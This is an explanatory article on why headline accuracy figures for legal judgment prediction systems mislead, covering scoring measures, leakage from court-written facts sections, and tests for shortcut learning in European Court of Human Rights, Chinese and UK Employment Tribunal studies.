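# Why headline accuracy figures for legal AI systems often mislead, and how to test what the systems can do

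## What an accuracy figure for a legal prediction system reports

Legal judgment prediction uses statistics or machine learning to output the result of a legal case, such as who wins a lawsuit, whether a defendant is guilty, or which charge fits a set of facts. Lawyers and computer scientists have worked on it since at least the 1960s, and the field grew quickly once courts began to publish decisions online in bulk. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers from the preceding ten years, 78 of them on Chinese courts. Many papers in the field report scores above 90%.

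An accuracy figure is the share of tested cases in which the system's output matched the recorded outcome. Its meaning depends on which cases the researchers tested, what information about them the system was given, and what counted as a match.

### How researchers build and score a system

Most of these systems learn from examples, which is called supervised machine learning. Researchers gather past cases and record an input for each, which is the information given to the system, and a label, which is the outcome. They give a learning algorithm most of the cases with their labels (the training set), and the algorithm works out which features of the input tend to go with which label. Then they run the trained system on the remaining cases (the test set) without the labels and count how many of its predictions match the actual outcomes. They use separate cases for the test because a system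 that had only memorised its training cases would score perfectly on them but might be useless on any others.

An experiment on the French Court of Cassation, the country's highest court for civil and criminal matters, shows the steps. In *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the Legal Domain*, Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues (2017) collected 126,865 rulings. The system's input was the case description attached to each ruling, from which the researchers deleted words that name the result, such as *cassation* (the court quashes the decision below) and its verb forms. The label was the type of ruling in the court's database. One version of the test had six types, but cassation and rejection of the appeal made up 97% of the cases. The system worked from single words and pairs of words. The researchers scored it by cross-validation, which meant splitting the rulings into ten parts, training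 on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating this until every part had served once as the test set.

The input can be coded variables instead of text. *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) predicts US Supreme Court decisions from variables such as the legal issue, the court the case came from and the month of oral argument.

Large language models can predict legal outcomes without first being trained on labelled cases. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on claims before the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They trained some in the usual way, on thousands of labelled claims. For another, they asked DeepSeek, a general-purpose language model, for one of three answers (win, lose or other), giving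 it either no solved examples or five. The task is still usually classification. According to *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models*, 96% of the studies that applied such models to judgment prediction set them a classification task, typically a choice between two verdicts such as guilty and not guilty.

Researchers have to choose how to label cases, and their choices affect the accuracy figure. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026), a study of US lawsuits, counts a dismissal on procedural grounds as a loss for the plaintiff, just like a judgment for the defendant. Watson and colleagues used DeepSeek to produce 32,030 training labels from the tribunal's judgments, but had a human expert label the 1,128 claims in the test set. When Şulea and colleagues sorted the French rulings into eight types instead of six,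 accuracy fell from 98.6% to 96.2%, although the court and the kind of document were the same.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 in 100 invented cases

Suppose a test set holds 100 criminal cases, and the court convicted in 90 of them. An imaginary system gives these answers:

| | Court convicted | Court acquitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System says guilty | 86 | 6 | 92 |
| System says not guilty | 4 | 4 | 8 |
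| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the system's answer matches the court's. In this example it is 86 plus 4 out of 100, or 90%. The base rate of an outcome is how often it occurs among the cases in question. The base rate of conviction here is also 90%, but that is a coincidence, since the base rate depends only on the cases and not on the system's answers.

Two further measures, precision and recall, are calculated for one outcome at a time. Precision is the share of the system's predictions of an outcome that are right. The system predicted acquittal eight times and was right four times, so its precision for acquittals is 50%. Recall is the share of cases with that outcome that the system predicted correctly. The court acquitted ten defendants and the system predicted four of those acquittals, so its recall for acquittals is 40%.

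The F1 score combines precision and recall as their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A system that answers "not guilty" only once, in the single case where acquittal is obvious, could have 100% precision and 10% recall. The ordinary average of those figures is 55%, but the F1 score is only 18%.

| Outcome | Precision | Recall | F1 |
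|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 86/92 = 93.5% | 86/90 = 95.6% | 94.5% |
| Not guilty | 4/8 = 50.0% | 4/10 = 40.0% | 44.4% |

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each outcome, here 69.5%, so the ten acquittals as a group count as much as the 90 convictions. A rule that always answers "guilty" would match the system's 90% accuracy and have a slightly higher F1 for guilty, 94.7%. But it would find no acquittals, so its F1 for acquittals would be zero and its macro-F1 only 47.4%. Watson and colleagues chose macro-F1 because their outcomes were also uneven: 48.8% of their tribunal claims failed, 39.5% succeeded, and only 11.7% ended in some other way.

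Macro-F1 is hard to explain to a client or a minister, because a score of 69.5% is not a share of anything. When one outcome is rare, a few predictions can also change the score sharply. If the imaginary system had recognised two more of the acquittals, its accuracy would have risen by two points and its macro-F1 by more than eight.

A paper's "average F1" may instead be an average that weights each outcome by its number of cases. For the invented system, the weighted figure is 89.5%, which is close to its accuracy. The French study's average F1 of 98.6% appears to be weighted, because its average recall equals its accuracy to the decimal in both versions of the test, and weighted recall always equals accuracy. The study's system did worst on the two rarest of the six rulings, but they were too rare to lower the average much.

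### Three tasks that share the name "prediction"

The same accuracy figure can come from very different tasks. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) separates outcome identification, outcome-based judgement categorisation (outcome classification for short) and outcome forecasting.

Outcome identification means finding the result stated in the full text of a judgment, including the ruling. In *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues did this to replace collecting eviction data by hand. It is useful clerical work, but a very high score on it is unsurprising because the text already contains the answer.

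In outcome classification, researchers remove the ruling from a judgment and ask the system to work out the result from the rest, usually the facts. But the court wrote its account of those facts when it already knew the result. In *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), an earlier collection of UK Employment Tribunal cases, for example, the facts and claims are the judges' own summaries of what the parties had said before or during the hearing. Classification may still help scholars find which facts and arguments go with which results.

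Forecasting means predicting an outcome using only what was available before the decision. Lera and colleagues did this for 102,721 civil cases in US state and federal courts. At each new filing, their model used the record up to that point to estimate the chances of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement. The researchers excluded the filing that recorded the result and everything else from that date onwards. The outcome the model rated most likely was correct in 61% of forecasts. Plaintiff losses, the most common outcome, made up 44% of the cases.

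Even a sound forecasting study yields more than one quotable accuracy figure. Lera and colleagues found that 95–97% of forecasts were correct when the model gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability. That figure is as true as the 61%, but it covers only cases that were easy for the model to predict. The 61% also gives more weight to cases with more documents. The model made a forecast at every document, so a case with ten documents counts five times as much as a case with two.

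The date of the input separates forecasting from classification. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues made this distinction in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021) and applied it to earlier work by some of the same researchers. They argue that a system whose input comes from text the court produced after deciding is still classifying, even if it learns from older cases and is tested on newer ones.

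Much of the confusion comes from the word "prediction". Lawyers use it for future events, but in machine learning it means whatever a model outputs for a case outside its training set. COHUBICOL's *Data-driven*, a glossary that explains computing terms to lawyers, defines machine learning as using historical data to make predictions for "new (i.e. unseen) data". Unseen means only that the model was not trained on the case, so a judgment from 1985 can be unseen data. As Medvedeva and McBride point out, a lawyer who wants to know the outcome of a decided case can read the judgment.

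Medvedeva and McBride hesitate to call even a lawyer's advice a prediction. Lawyers seldom offer just a "win" or "lose", or a percentage. They warn that the court may not believe the client's account, that new issues may come up in the proceedings, or that the law may change. Medvedeva and McBride also think the mismatch matters beyond terminology, because it determines whether a system is useful to the people whom papers name as its users. Someone deciding whether to sue needs to know what a court will do, and a classification score does not measure how well a system predicts this.

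### Predicting a decision and making one

Readers often infer from a high score that the system could decide the case itself, which none of the three tasks tests. Headlines about robot judges imply the same. But a match with the recorded outcome shows only that the system reached the same answer, not that it did so on grounds a court could lawfully use. For example, the month of oral argument may help predict a Supreme Court vote, but no justice could give it as a reason in an opinion. Medvedeva and colleagues call prediction a very different task from decision-making and describe their own systems as making guesses based on patterns in the words of a case.

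Deciding is also much harder to score. In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) divide legal uses of AI into processing information, work that involves creativity, reasoning or judgment, and predicting the future. For each, they ask whether a clear correct answer exists and whether the system's input contains the relevant information. Finding the outcome in a Dutch eviction judgment largely meets both conditions. A forecast eventually has a clear answer, but the input may lack facts that sway the court. Legal judgment often has no single correct answer, because competent lawyers can disagree about how to argue a case and judges about how to resolve it.

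Kapoor and colleagues also use the term construct validity, from testing theory, for the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Their example is the bar exam, which tests knowledge of legal subjects more than practical legal skills, so a language model's high mark is weak evidence that it could serve a client. Agreement with past verdicts has the same weakness when it is used to test judging, because a system gets no credit for sound reasons and scores higher if it repeats a court's errors.

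### Some published figures, and what to ask about them

The best-known figures are several years old. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, by Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, reported an average accuracy of 79% in 2016. The French study of 2017 reached 98.6%, which later papers round to 99%. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Predicting the Law Area and Decisions of French Supreme Court Cases* (2017), reported 96.9% with six types of ruling and 92.8% with eight. Also in 2017, Katz and colleagues reported 70.2% for the outcomes of US Supreme Court cases and 71.9% for the votes of individual justices. In December 2021, press reports said that a system for prosecutors in Shanghai chose charges with 97% accuracy.

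It would be a mistake to read these numbers as a ranking. Before relying on any of them, or on a newer one, a reader should ask the following, roughly in this order:

1. Did the input exist before the decision, or did someone write it afterwards?
2. If it came afterwards, how much of the score depends on wording that gives the answer away?
3. What would a very simple rule have scored on the same cases, such as always naming the commonest outcome?
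4. Where courts convict almost everyone, how many of the acquitted defendants does the system call guilty?
5. If the system predicts charges or prosecutions, what happened to the cases that prosecutors dropped, and are they in the data?
6. Are the test cases later than the training cases, and too recent for a language model to have read about them?
7. If the claim is that the system can decide cases, has anyone tested its reasons as well as its answers?

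## Checking whether the input was written before the decision

The usual input for outcome classification is the facts section of a judgment. The court finishes writing this section after it knows the result, so the wording can reveal the result even though the section looks like what a lawyer would have known before the hearing. This is a form of leakage, in which the test input contains information that helps reveal the answer but would not be available when making a real prediction.

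### How a facts section comes to carry the outcome

*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a lease dispute from a Chinese dataset that shows the process. A landlord sued a restaurant for 142,082 yuan in rent, fees and penalties, and the two sides disagreed about when the restaurant had left. The landlord offered evidence that the restaurant was still there on 7 July 2023. The restaurant produced a closure application and a chat log to show that it had left on 31 May. The judge found that the restaurant had not moved out before 7 July and owed rent for June, and the court awarded the landlord 35,752 yuan.

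The parties disputed the moving date, but the judgment states it as a fact. The judge has already weighed the chat log against the landlord's documents, so a system that reads the court's version can skip most of the work of predicting the decision on the June rent.

Courts also leave out facts that don't bear on the legal rules they consider relevant, as Medvedeva and McBride explain. Suppose the restaurant had also complained about a leaking roof. The judgment might spend a page on the roof if the judge decided that the leak excused part of the rent, but a line or nothing if the judge decided that repairs had nothing to do with the rent. The length of that discussion is therefore a clue to who won, and it did not exist when the restaurant's lawyer was preparing the case.

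The judge also has to justify the result, and some accounts of the facts support it better than others. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, call highlighting the favourable facts cherry-picking and leaving out the unfavourable ones lemon-dropping. A judge can do either in good faith, since readers expect a judgment to explain its conclusion, and reciting every fact in the file would make it worse.

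Early accounts would differ from the final one even if every judge wrote neutrally, because each side revises its story to answer the other's, and witnesses may change theirs at a hearing.

### A verdict left in the text and a story shaped by the verdict

Text taken from a judgment can leak the result even when the result is not stated outright. The simplest leak is an explicit statement of the result that is left in the input. Paragraph 50 of *Palau-Martinez v. France*, a 2003 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, says that the Court "has found a violation of Articles 8 and 14". A system that sees this sentence can predict the outcome without any legal insight. A researcher can delete such a sentence, but can't delete a subtler leak, in which the selection and wording of the facts favour the result.

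The 2016 study of the European Court by Aletras and colleagues, which reported 79% accuracy, has drawn criticism on both counts. The researchers took 584 judgments on three articles of the European Convention on Human Rights (the ban on torture, the right to a fair trial and the right to private life), half of which found a violation. They used software to split each judgment into its standard sections and remove the part announcing the result. They reached 79% by combining "topics", clusters of words and phrases that tend to appear in the same cases, with the section called "Circumstances", the Court's own account of what happened to the applicant.

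Pasquale and Cashwell object that the Court released that section together with the decision. They compare the exercise to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal for breakfast yesterday from a nutritional report on what was on the plate. Medvedeva and colleagues add that the data extraction left passages of the Court's reasoning that mention the outcome in the training input, which made the performance look better than it was. A later study by some of the same group corrected this error and reached an average of 75%, but it covered nine articles instead of three, so the four-point difference does not measure the effect of the error. The later study also still used text from judgments, so it dealt only with the crude form of leakage, where the input mentions the outcome.

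Some counts in the 2016 paper suggest that the extraction went wrong. Aletras and colleagues report that 360 of their cases had no legal reasoning section because the Court had declared them inadmissible. Inadmissible cases count as non-violations, but the dataset held only 292 non-violations. An article-by-article comparison implies that at least 68 judgments finding a violation also lacked the section, which is odd, since the Court gives legal reasons when it finds against a state. If the software missed some headings, the reasoning may have ended up under another one.

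The French study by Şulea and colleagues shows how easily a fix for one form can be mistaken for a fix for both. They deleted words that name the ruling and wrote that this "simulates the knowledge a lawyer would have prior to entering court". It does not, because the lawyer would not have had the rest of the description either.

Aletras and colleagues had no access to applications or to the parties' briefs, so they used judgments as a stand-in. They acknowledged that the Court's wording might be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome". Legal Futures' *The robot judge* reported without this caveat that artificial intelligence had predicted the Court's decisions "to 79% accuracy", and likened this to a 2004 statistical model's 75% on the US Supreme Court. The comparison makes sense only if both systems used information that existed before the decision.

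The 2016 paper also offers a defence that other researchers could use. The European Court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established, so more than one decision-maker has approved the account. The Court also has to appear neutral, which makes glaring omissions unlikely. And in most cases the parties seem to accept the facts and argue only about their legal significance, although the researchers base this on what they call a cursory examination.

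Pasquale and Cashwell reply that none of this shows how much the problem shrinks. A court that cannot admit to bias may hide it better. A forecaster needs to know how the parties described the facts before the Court wrote its section. The point about national courts has some merit, but it suggests a better experiment. If the facts come from the national judgments, those judgments could serve as the input, because they predate the European decision.

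### How many studies used text from before the decision

Medvedeva and McBride tried to count the studies whose data would have been available before the decision. They looked for English-language papers published from 2014 to August 2023 that reported experiments on court decisions, but left out work on other bodies, such as the World Intellectual Property Organization. They found 171 papers and relied on each paper's description of its data.

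Only 12 papers in the survey, about 7%, used suitable data, and seven of those used text. Three more might have qualified, but Medvedeva and McBride could not tell because the data was private. The survey may also have missed some papers or misclassified some that were vaguely described, though a few such errors would not change the overall result much. These figures do not show whether the share has risen since 2023.

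The 12 papers covered nine courts and reported accuracies of 56 to 79%. These are some of the results that Medvedeva and McBride list:

| Input | What the system predicted | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| The court's early summary of an application | European Court of Human Rights decisions | 75% accuracy in one study, 65–68% in a later one |
| Plaintiffs' claims | US class actions | 67% accuracy |
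| Complaints | Motions in civil lawsuits | 61% accuracy |
| Legal briefs | US court rulings | MCC 0.48 |
| Lower-court decisions | German tax appeals | F1 57% |
| Lower-court decisions | Brazilian federal appeals | MCC 0.37 |
| Coded variables | US Supreme Court decisions | 70% accuracy |
| Coded variables and oral argument | US Supreme Court decisions | 74% accuracy |
| Case data with weather and news trends | Asylum decisions | 79% accuracy |

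MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. A perfect system scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.

Only one of the text-based papers, *JURI SAYS* by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, got above 70% accuracy. It describes a website they built to forecast pending European Court cases. The accuracy figure is a little uncertain, because the survey gives 75% while the 2021 paper by some of the same researchers gives around 70%.

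Leakage may not explain all of the difference between the 56–79% scores and the scores above 90% elsewhere in the field. The table mixes courts, questions and measures, and some courts are harder to predict. A complaint or a brief usually gives only one party's view. The appeal studies cover only losing parties who chose to appeal, and these may differ from those who did not.

Researchers use judgments as input partly for convenience. Ready-made test collections let research groups compare their scores, and several popular ones take their inputs from the facts in judgments. Medvedeva and McBride name CAIL2018, which has more than two million Chinese cases, the European Court part of LexGLUE, and an Indian collection called ILDC. They consider such collections of little or no help for predicting future judgments. A reader who sees one of these names beside an accuracy figure therefore knows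 that the input came from judgments.

### The same cases described before and after the decision

A fairer comparison uses the same cases and changes only the description. Medvedeva and colleagues did this in 2021 for the European Court, which publishes a suitable early document. When an application passes the first checks, the Court may "communicate" it to the government concerned by sending a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them, with questions for the government to answer. In one case against Hungary, it asked whether cramped prison conditions had amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment. The Court puts these summaries online, often years before it rules.

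The researchers matched each summary to the later decision by application number. This gave them two inputs for every case, the early summary with its questions and the facts section written at the end. They labelled a case "violation" if the Court found that the state had breached at least one article. They labelled cases that the Court had rejected as inadmissible on their merits "no violation", because they considered these clearer versions of the same result.

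The researchers tested three models. One was a support vector machine (SVM), a fairly simple method that gives weights to words and short phrases. The other two, LEGAL-BERT and H-BERT, built on BERT, a type of language model that learns general patterns from a large body of text before researchers adapt it to a task. LEGAL-BERT learned these patterns from legal texts. H-BERT, a version for longer documents, processed the facts one at a time and then combined them. For each test year from 2016 to 2020, the researchers trained the models on cases decided from 2000 up to the year before. They trained and tested separately on each kind of text, so a model tested on early summaries had also been trained on early summaries.

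The results below are macro-F1 scores.

| Model and input | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, judgment facts | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SVM, early summary | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| H-BERT, judgment facts | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| H-BERT, early summary | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| LEGAL-BERT, judgment facts | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
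| LEGAL-BERT, early summary | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

From 2016 to 2019, every model scored higher on facts taken from the judgment than on facts written before the decision. The gap ranged from 11 to 30 points and averaged about 19. Medvedeva and McBride quote H-BERT's 2019 scores, 0.92 against 0.64, but that 28-point gap is one of the widest in the table. H-BERT's gap in the three earlier years was 16 to 18 points, so the 19-point average is probably a better summary.

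The table also shows that which model looks best can depend on the input. On judgment facts, the two language models beat the SVM in all four years, sometimes by a wide margin. On early summaries, they had no consistent advantage, and LEGAL-BERT was the worst of the three every year. In 2019, LEGAL-BERT scored 0.90 on judgment facts and 0.60 on early summaries. A firm that chose it over the SVM because of its results on judgments would have ended up with the worse model for forecasting.

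In 2020, scores on the judgment facts fell sharply. H-BERT scored higher on the early summaries (0.60 against 0.56), LEGAL-BERT scored the same on both, and the SVM scored one point higher on the judgment facts. By plain accuracy, all three models did better on the early summaries. Nearly all of the change from 2019 came from the judgment facts, where the share of violations H-BERT identified fell from 93% to 38%. On the early summaries, it identified 63% in both years.

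Medvedeva and colleagues had no explanation. They checked the length, vocabulary and format of the 2020 judgments, along with the mix of countries, and found nothing unusual. The Court had decided only 4% fewer cases than in 2019 and had adopted no new policies. The pandemic was an unlikely cause because the cases had begun before it. They called the year an anomaly and left open whether the pattern would continue.

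The results from four of the five years are good evidence that using facts taken from judgments inflates scores at this court. The fifth year's result is a reason not to assume that the gap is constant and subtract it from other studies' figures.

### Is the whole gap leakage?

Defenders of judgment data can reasonably reply that an early document may produce a lower score just because it contains less information that a system could legitimately use. The European Court's summary gives only the applicant's side. By the time the Court writes its judgment, it has also heard from the government, and a fuller account should make the result easier to work out even if nobody has slanted it.

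Medvedeva and colleagues accept part of this, and their results support it. Their models recognised violations better than non-violations when given early summaries. The SVM's F1 scores for 2019 were 0.73 for violations and 0.57 for non-violations. When it was given the facts stated in the judgments, the scores were almost equal, at 0.79 and 0.80. One would expect this pattern if the early summaries lacked the government's defence.

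The judgment facts were slightly longer than the early summaries, about 2,000 words on average against 1,800, so the researchers tested whether length explained the gap in scores. They cut text from the middle of each facts section until it was about as long as the early summary, then ran the SVM again. It scored 0.77 for 2018, 0.83 for 2019 and 0.61 for 2020, compared with 0.78, 0.79 and 0.62 on the full text, so the extra length did not cause the gap. Medvedeva and colleagues conclude that the ruling affects how the Court formulates the facts. However, the test does not show that slant caused the gap, because the shortened text still covered both sides of the case.

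LEGAL-BERT scored 0.90 in 2019, even though it can read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), a fraction of a typical facts section. If it read from the beginning, as such models usually do, its input was mostly background, because the researchers say the first facts tend to concern the procedure and the applicant. This also suggests that something other than richer facts explains the score. One possible explanation is the type of document. The "no violation" group included inadmissible cases, and if their facts came from admissibility decisions, which may open differently from full judgments, a model could have learned to tell the two apart. This is speculation, but it would be easy to check.

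Scores can rise as a case progresses even when the data contains no judgment. Medvedeva and colleagues describe a study by Branting and others that tried to predict whether the bar association would investigate misconduct complaints against American lawyers. The best weighted F1 was 0.52 using only the text of the complaint. Adding details such as the lawyer's history raised it to 0.55, and adding the allegation codes that intake staff assigned to each complaint raised it to 0.70. Later information does help, as the defenders say, but staff who pick a code have already formed a view of the complaint, and the decision to investigate may partly reflect that view.

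Liu and colleagues come closer to a direct test, because their early input covers both sides. They took 657 Chinese civil cases of ten types, including the lease dispute, and asked language models whether the court had fully supported, partly supported or rejected each of the plaintiff's claims. The models were given the claims with either the list of evidence or the facts as the court found them. The four general-purpose models averaged 46.7% accuracy from the evidence and 50.5% from the facts. The gap is 3.7 points, or 7.42% of the higher score, which is the figure reported in the paper. When the models first had to predict the facts from the evidence and then the judgment, they averaged 48.2%, closing a bit over a third of the gap.

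Once the input covers both sides, judgment facts keep little of their advantage, which at face value favours the defenders. But Liu and colleagues extracted the evidence lists from the judgments themselves, using GPT-4o, a language model, and dropped cases in which the court had described the evidence too vaguely. Both inputs therefore come from text that the court wrote knowing the result, which could make the gap look too small. Courts also lose detail when they summarise evidence, which could make the gap look too large.

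The models in the European study had also been trained on hundreds or thousands of judgments, so they could learn which phrases went with which result. Liu and colleagues gave their models instructions but didn't train them on labelled judgments. Such a model can use a finding that the restaurant left in July, but it has had less chance to learn how a particular court writes. Leakage in trained systems could therefore be larger than the small gap in the Chinese results suggests.

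The average also hides differences between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, the two best models in the study, gained 5.1 and 5.6 points from the court's facts, while the weakest general-purpose model gained nothing. All the models date from 2024, so the absolute scores are old. The order of the evidence also had a large effect. In cases where both sides had filed evidence, the two-step version of Claude 3.5 scored 49.6% when the plaintiff's evidence came first and 39.8% when the defendant's did. A four-point difference is hard to interpret when reordering the evidence can change accuracy by about ten points.

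The court's facts added 2.3 points on average where both sides had filed evidence, and 5.9 where the defendant had filed nothing. This does not fit either explanation well. If judgment facts help because the judge has resolved the disputes, they should help most where both sides filed evidence. Perhaps a one-sided evidence list omits more information that the court's facts then supply, or perhaps contested cases were too hard for these models whichever facts they were given.

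So the gap probably comes from both leakage and missing information, in proportions that nobody has measured well. Masking the revealing words, which the next section covers, is one way to examine the leakage. The proportions don't affect which score to use for a forecast, because an applicant who has not seen the government's defence cannot give it to a system, even if it is legitimate evidence. They matter more to someone trying to improve forecasts, because a developer can collect missing information earlier but cannot benefit from a judgment's slant before the judgment is written.

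### How to date the input

The check starts by identifying who would use the system and when. Medvedeva and McBride complain that most papers name only "legal professionals" as their users, although a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer see different documents at different times. Someone thinking of applying to the European Court has their own account and the decisions of the national courts, usually in the national language. A law firm has its own written submissions. Some tools fail this check. ADELE, a website for Italian and Bulgarian value-added tax cases, lets users type in their claims and returns a prediction, but according to Medvedeva and McBride, its developers neither trained nor tested it on claims written by users.

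The next step is to list the documents that exist on that day and count how many cases have them. At the European Court, more documents become available as a case proceeds. The early summary appears if the Court communicates the application, which it does for roughly 15 to 20% of them. For some cases, a press release follows in the week before the Court tries them, and Medvedeva has experimented with forecasting from those. In 2020 the Court dismissed 37,289 applications and decided only 1,901 by judgment. An accuracy of 65% on communicated cases is therefore of little use to someone who has yet to apply, because most applications are never communicated.

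Then every item in the input needs a date. Suppose the restaurant's lawyer in the lease dispute wants a forecast a week before the hearing:

| Input field | When it comes into existence | Can the lawyer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum the landlord claims | When the landlord files the case | Yes |
| Evidence from both sides | Before the trial | Yes, in the parties' own documents, but not as the judgment summarises it |
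| Moving date according to each side | When each side states its case | Yes, as two competing dates |
| Moving date the court accepted | With the judgment | No |
| Rent the court found due | With the judgment | No |
| Type of dispute | At filing if the court office assigns it, or later if a researcher takes it from the judgment | Only in the first case |

A field's name may not show whether its value was known before the decision. Medvedeva and McBride give the example of a study of construction disputes that used the value of the claim. That value might be the sum in the original submission, which is fine to use, or the sum settled during the proceedings, which may not be known until the judgment.

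Coded variables need this check as well as text, because each has two dates: when the underlying fact arose and when someone recorded it. In the database behind many US Supreme Court studies, including the one by Katz and colleagues, legal experts code each case after the Court has dealt with it. This doesn't matter for the month of oral argument, which anyone would record the same way. But naming the main legal issue takes judgment, and an expert who has read the opinion may choose a different issue from one who has read only the briefs. Testers can check for this by having people who don't know the result code the early documents, at least for a sample of cases, and comparing their answers with the database.

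Sometimes the user gives the system information that comes from the decision. Medvedeva and McBride describe a system for European fair-trial cases that works through a decision tree and asks the user about the factors at its ends. Only a judge can settle some of those questions with authority. Such a system's score therefore depends partly on who answered the questions and what they knew at the time.

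These rules apply most strictly to the test set. Medvedeva and McBride accept that old judgments may be useful for training, so their presence in the training data is no reason to dismiss a study. But nothing in the test input should derive from the judgments the system is meant to predict. The most dependable way to ensure this is to collect documents from pending cases, record the forecasts, and wait for the court to rule, because the judgments don't exist when the documents are collected. The JURI SAYS website, which Medvedeva and colleagues set up to show forecasts next to the European Court's eventual decisions, takes a similar approach. This method is slow, because the Court can take years to decide a case.

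## Measuring how much of a score comes from wording that gives the answer away

Researchers often have only published judgments to work with. At the UK Employment Tribunal, for example, the worker's claim form and the employer's response would be good input for a forecast, but researchers can rarely get them. Testers can still measure how much a score depends on wording that reveals the result. This dependence is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model does well on a test by using clues that have little to do with the intended task.

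Watson and colleagues looked for shortcuts in tribunal claims in four ways. They compared scores on claims with and without visible giveaways, trained a model only on giveaway phrases, deleted the phrases from the test claims, and deleted them before training. Anyone with a set of judgments can run the same tests, though it is easy to conclude too much from the results.

### The tribunal claims and the 200 flagged phrases

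The study, from July 2026, covers 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. One judgment often decides several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, and each can end differently. The input for each claim was a few words naming it and a summary of the facts in about 80 words. GPT-4 had extracted these summaries from the finished judgments for *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, and Watson and colleagues say the instructions given to GPT-4 were designed to keep the outcome out. They put all the claims from each judgment in either the training set or the test set, so that a model could not learn about a test case from another claim in the same judgment.

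Their best model was a simple one that used the 5,000 most common three-word phrases in the text and learned a weight for each phrase and outcome. On the 1,128 expert-labelled test claims, it scored a macro-F1 of 62.27 out of 100. A model that always answered "lose" would score about 22.

The researchers then had DeepSeek go through the 5,000 phrases, without seeing the weights or the outcomes, and pick out any that plausibly disclosed the result. It flagged 200 of them, or 4%, including "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend". These are the scores with and without the flagged phrases:

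| What the model could use | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| All phrases in training, but no flagged ones in the test claims | 60.85 |
| No flagged phrases in training or testing | 61.62 |

### Comparing clean claims with leaky ones

The simplest test compares a model's score on leaky claims, whose input gives away the outcome, with its score on clean ones. The difference is the leakage gap, and measuring it requires no change to the model. Two law PhD students read the input for every test claim, and at least one of them marked 289 claims (25.6%) as leaky. Nearly all the trained models did substantially better on these claims than on the clean ones.

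We would expect a gap like this if the models used the giveaways, but leaky claims might also be easier for other reasons. A claim described in its summary as struck out may have had an obvious defect, such as a missed deadline, that a model could spot without the giveaway. The two groups may also contain different mixes of wins and losses, which alone can change macro-F1.

One model scored no higher on the leaky claims than on the others. It used single words instead of phrases, and Watson and colleagues suggest that it therefore could not recognise giveaways such as "was unfairly dismissed". In employment cases "dismissed" on its own is a poor clue, since it can refer to the worker or the claim. If the leaky claims had simply been easier, this model should probably have done better on them too, so its result is modest evidence that the phrases caused the gap in the other models' scores.

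A model with no gap could still be using leaked information. The students were instructed to mark a claim only if the text explicitly revealed the outcome, as in "the claim for unfair dismissal was struck out", and were advised to spend about a minute and a half on each claim. A summary that just leans towards the employer would therefore count as clean, and a model could use that slant in both groups.

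### Training on the flagged phrases alone

Given only the 200 flagged phrases, the model scored 56.07. That is about 85% of the way from the always-lose score to the full model's score, and higher than the roughly 51 scored by the two students, who had the same input as the full model. A model can therefore get a respectable score on this dataset with very little information about a case, although the full model may have reached its score in a different way.

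Researchers have also studied this problem in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models often do well when they see only the second sentence, because the people who wrote the examples left clues in it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) reports 70% accuracy from partial input on one dataset and 91% from both sentences.

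They then rewrote the context in 600 examples from two datasets so that the right answer changed, but left the part containing the clue alone. A model that relied on the clue would have kept giving the old answer. The full model gave the new answer at least 75% of the time in seven of the eight kinds of edit, but only 42% of the time in the eighth. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models given the full input rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

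A lawyer could run this experiment on tribunal claims by keeping "claimant failed to" in a summary and rewriting the other facts so that the claim should succeed. This takes more work than deleting phrases, but it directly tests whether the model's answer depends on the facts.

Some of the 200 phrases may not be leaks. One of the study's examples of a giveaway is "unauthorised deduction from", which the model treated as a strong sign of a win. But an unauthorised deduction from wages is a type of claim, which the worker knows on the day of filing. Some types succeed far more often than others. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Employment Tribunals and EAT Statistics, 2011-12* (2012), 5,100 claims of this type succeeded at a hearing that year and 2,300 failed, a success rate of 69%. For race discrimination, 140 succeeded and 810 failed, a rate of 15%. A model that learned this difference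 would be using information that a real forecaster has.

"Claimant failed to" is similarly ambiguous. It is part of the tribunal's finding when followed by "prove her case", but when followed by "attend work" it may describe something that happened months before anyone filed a claim.

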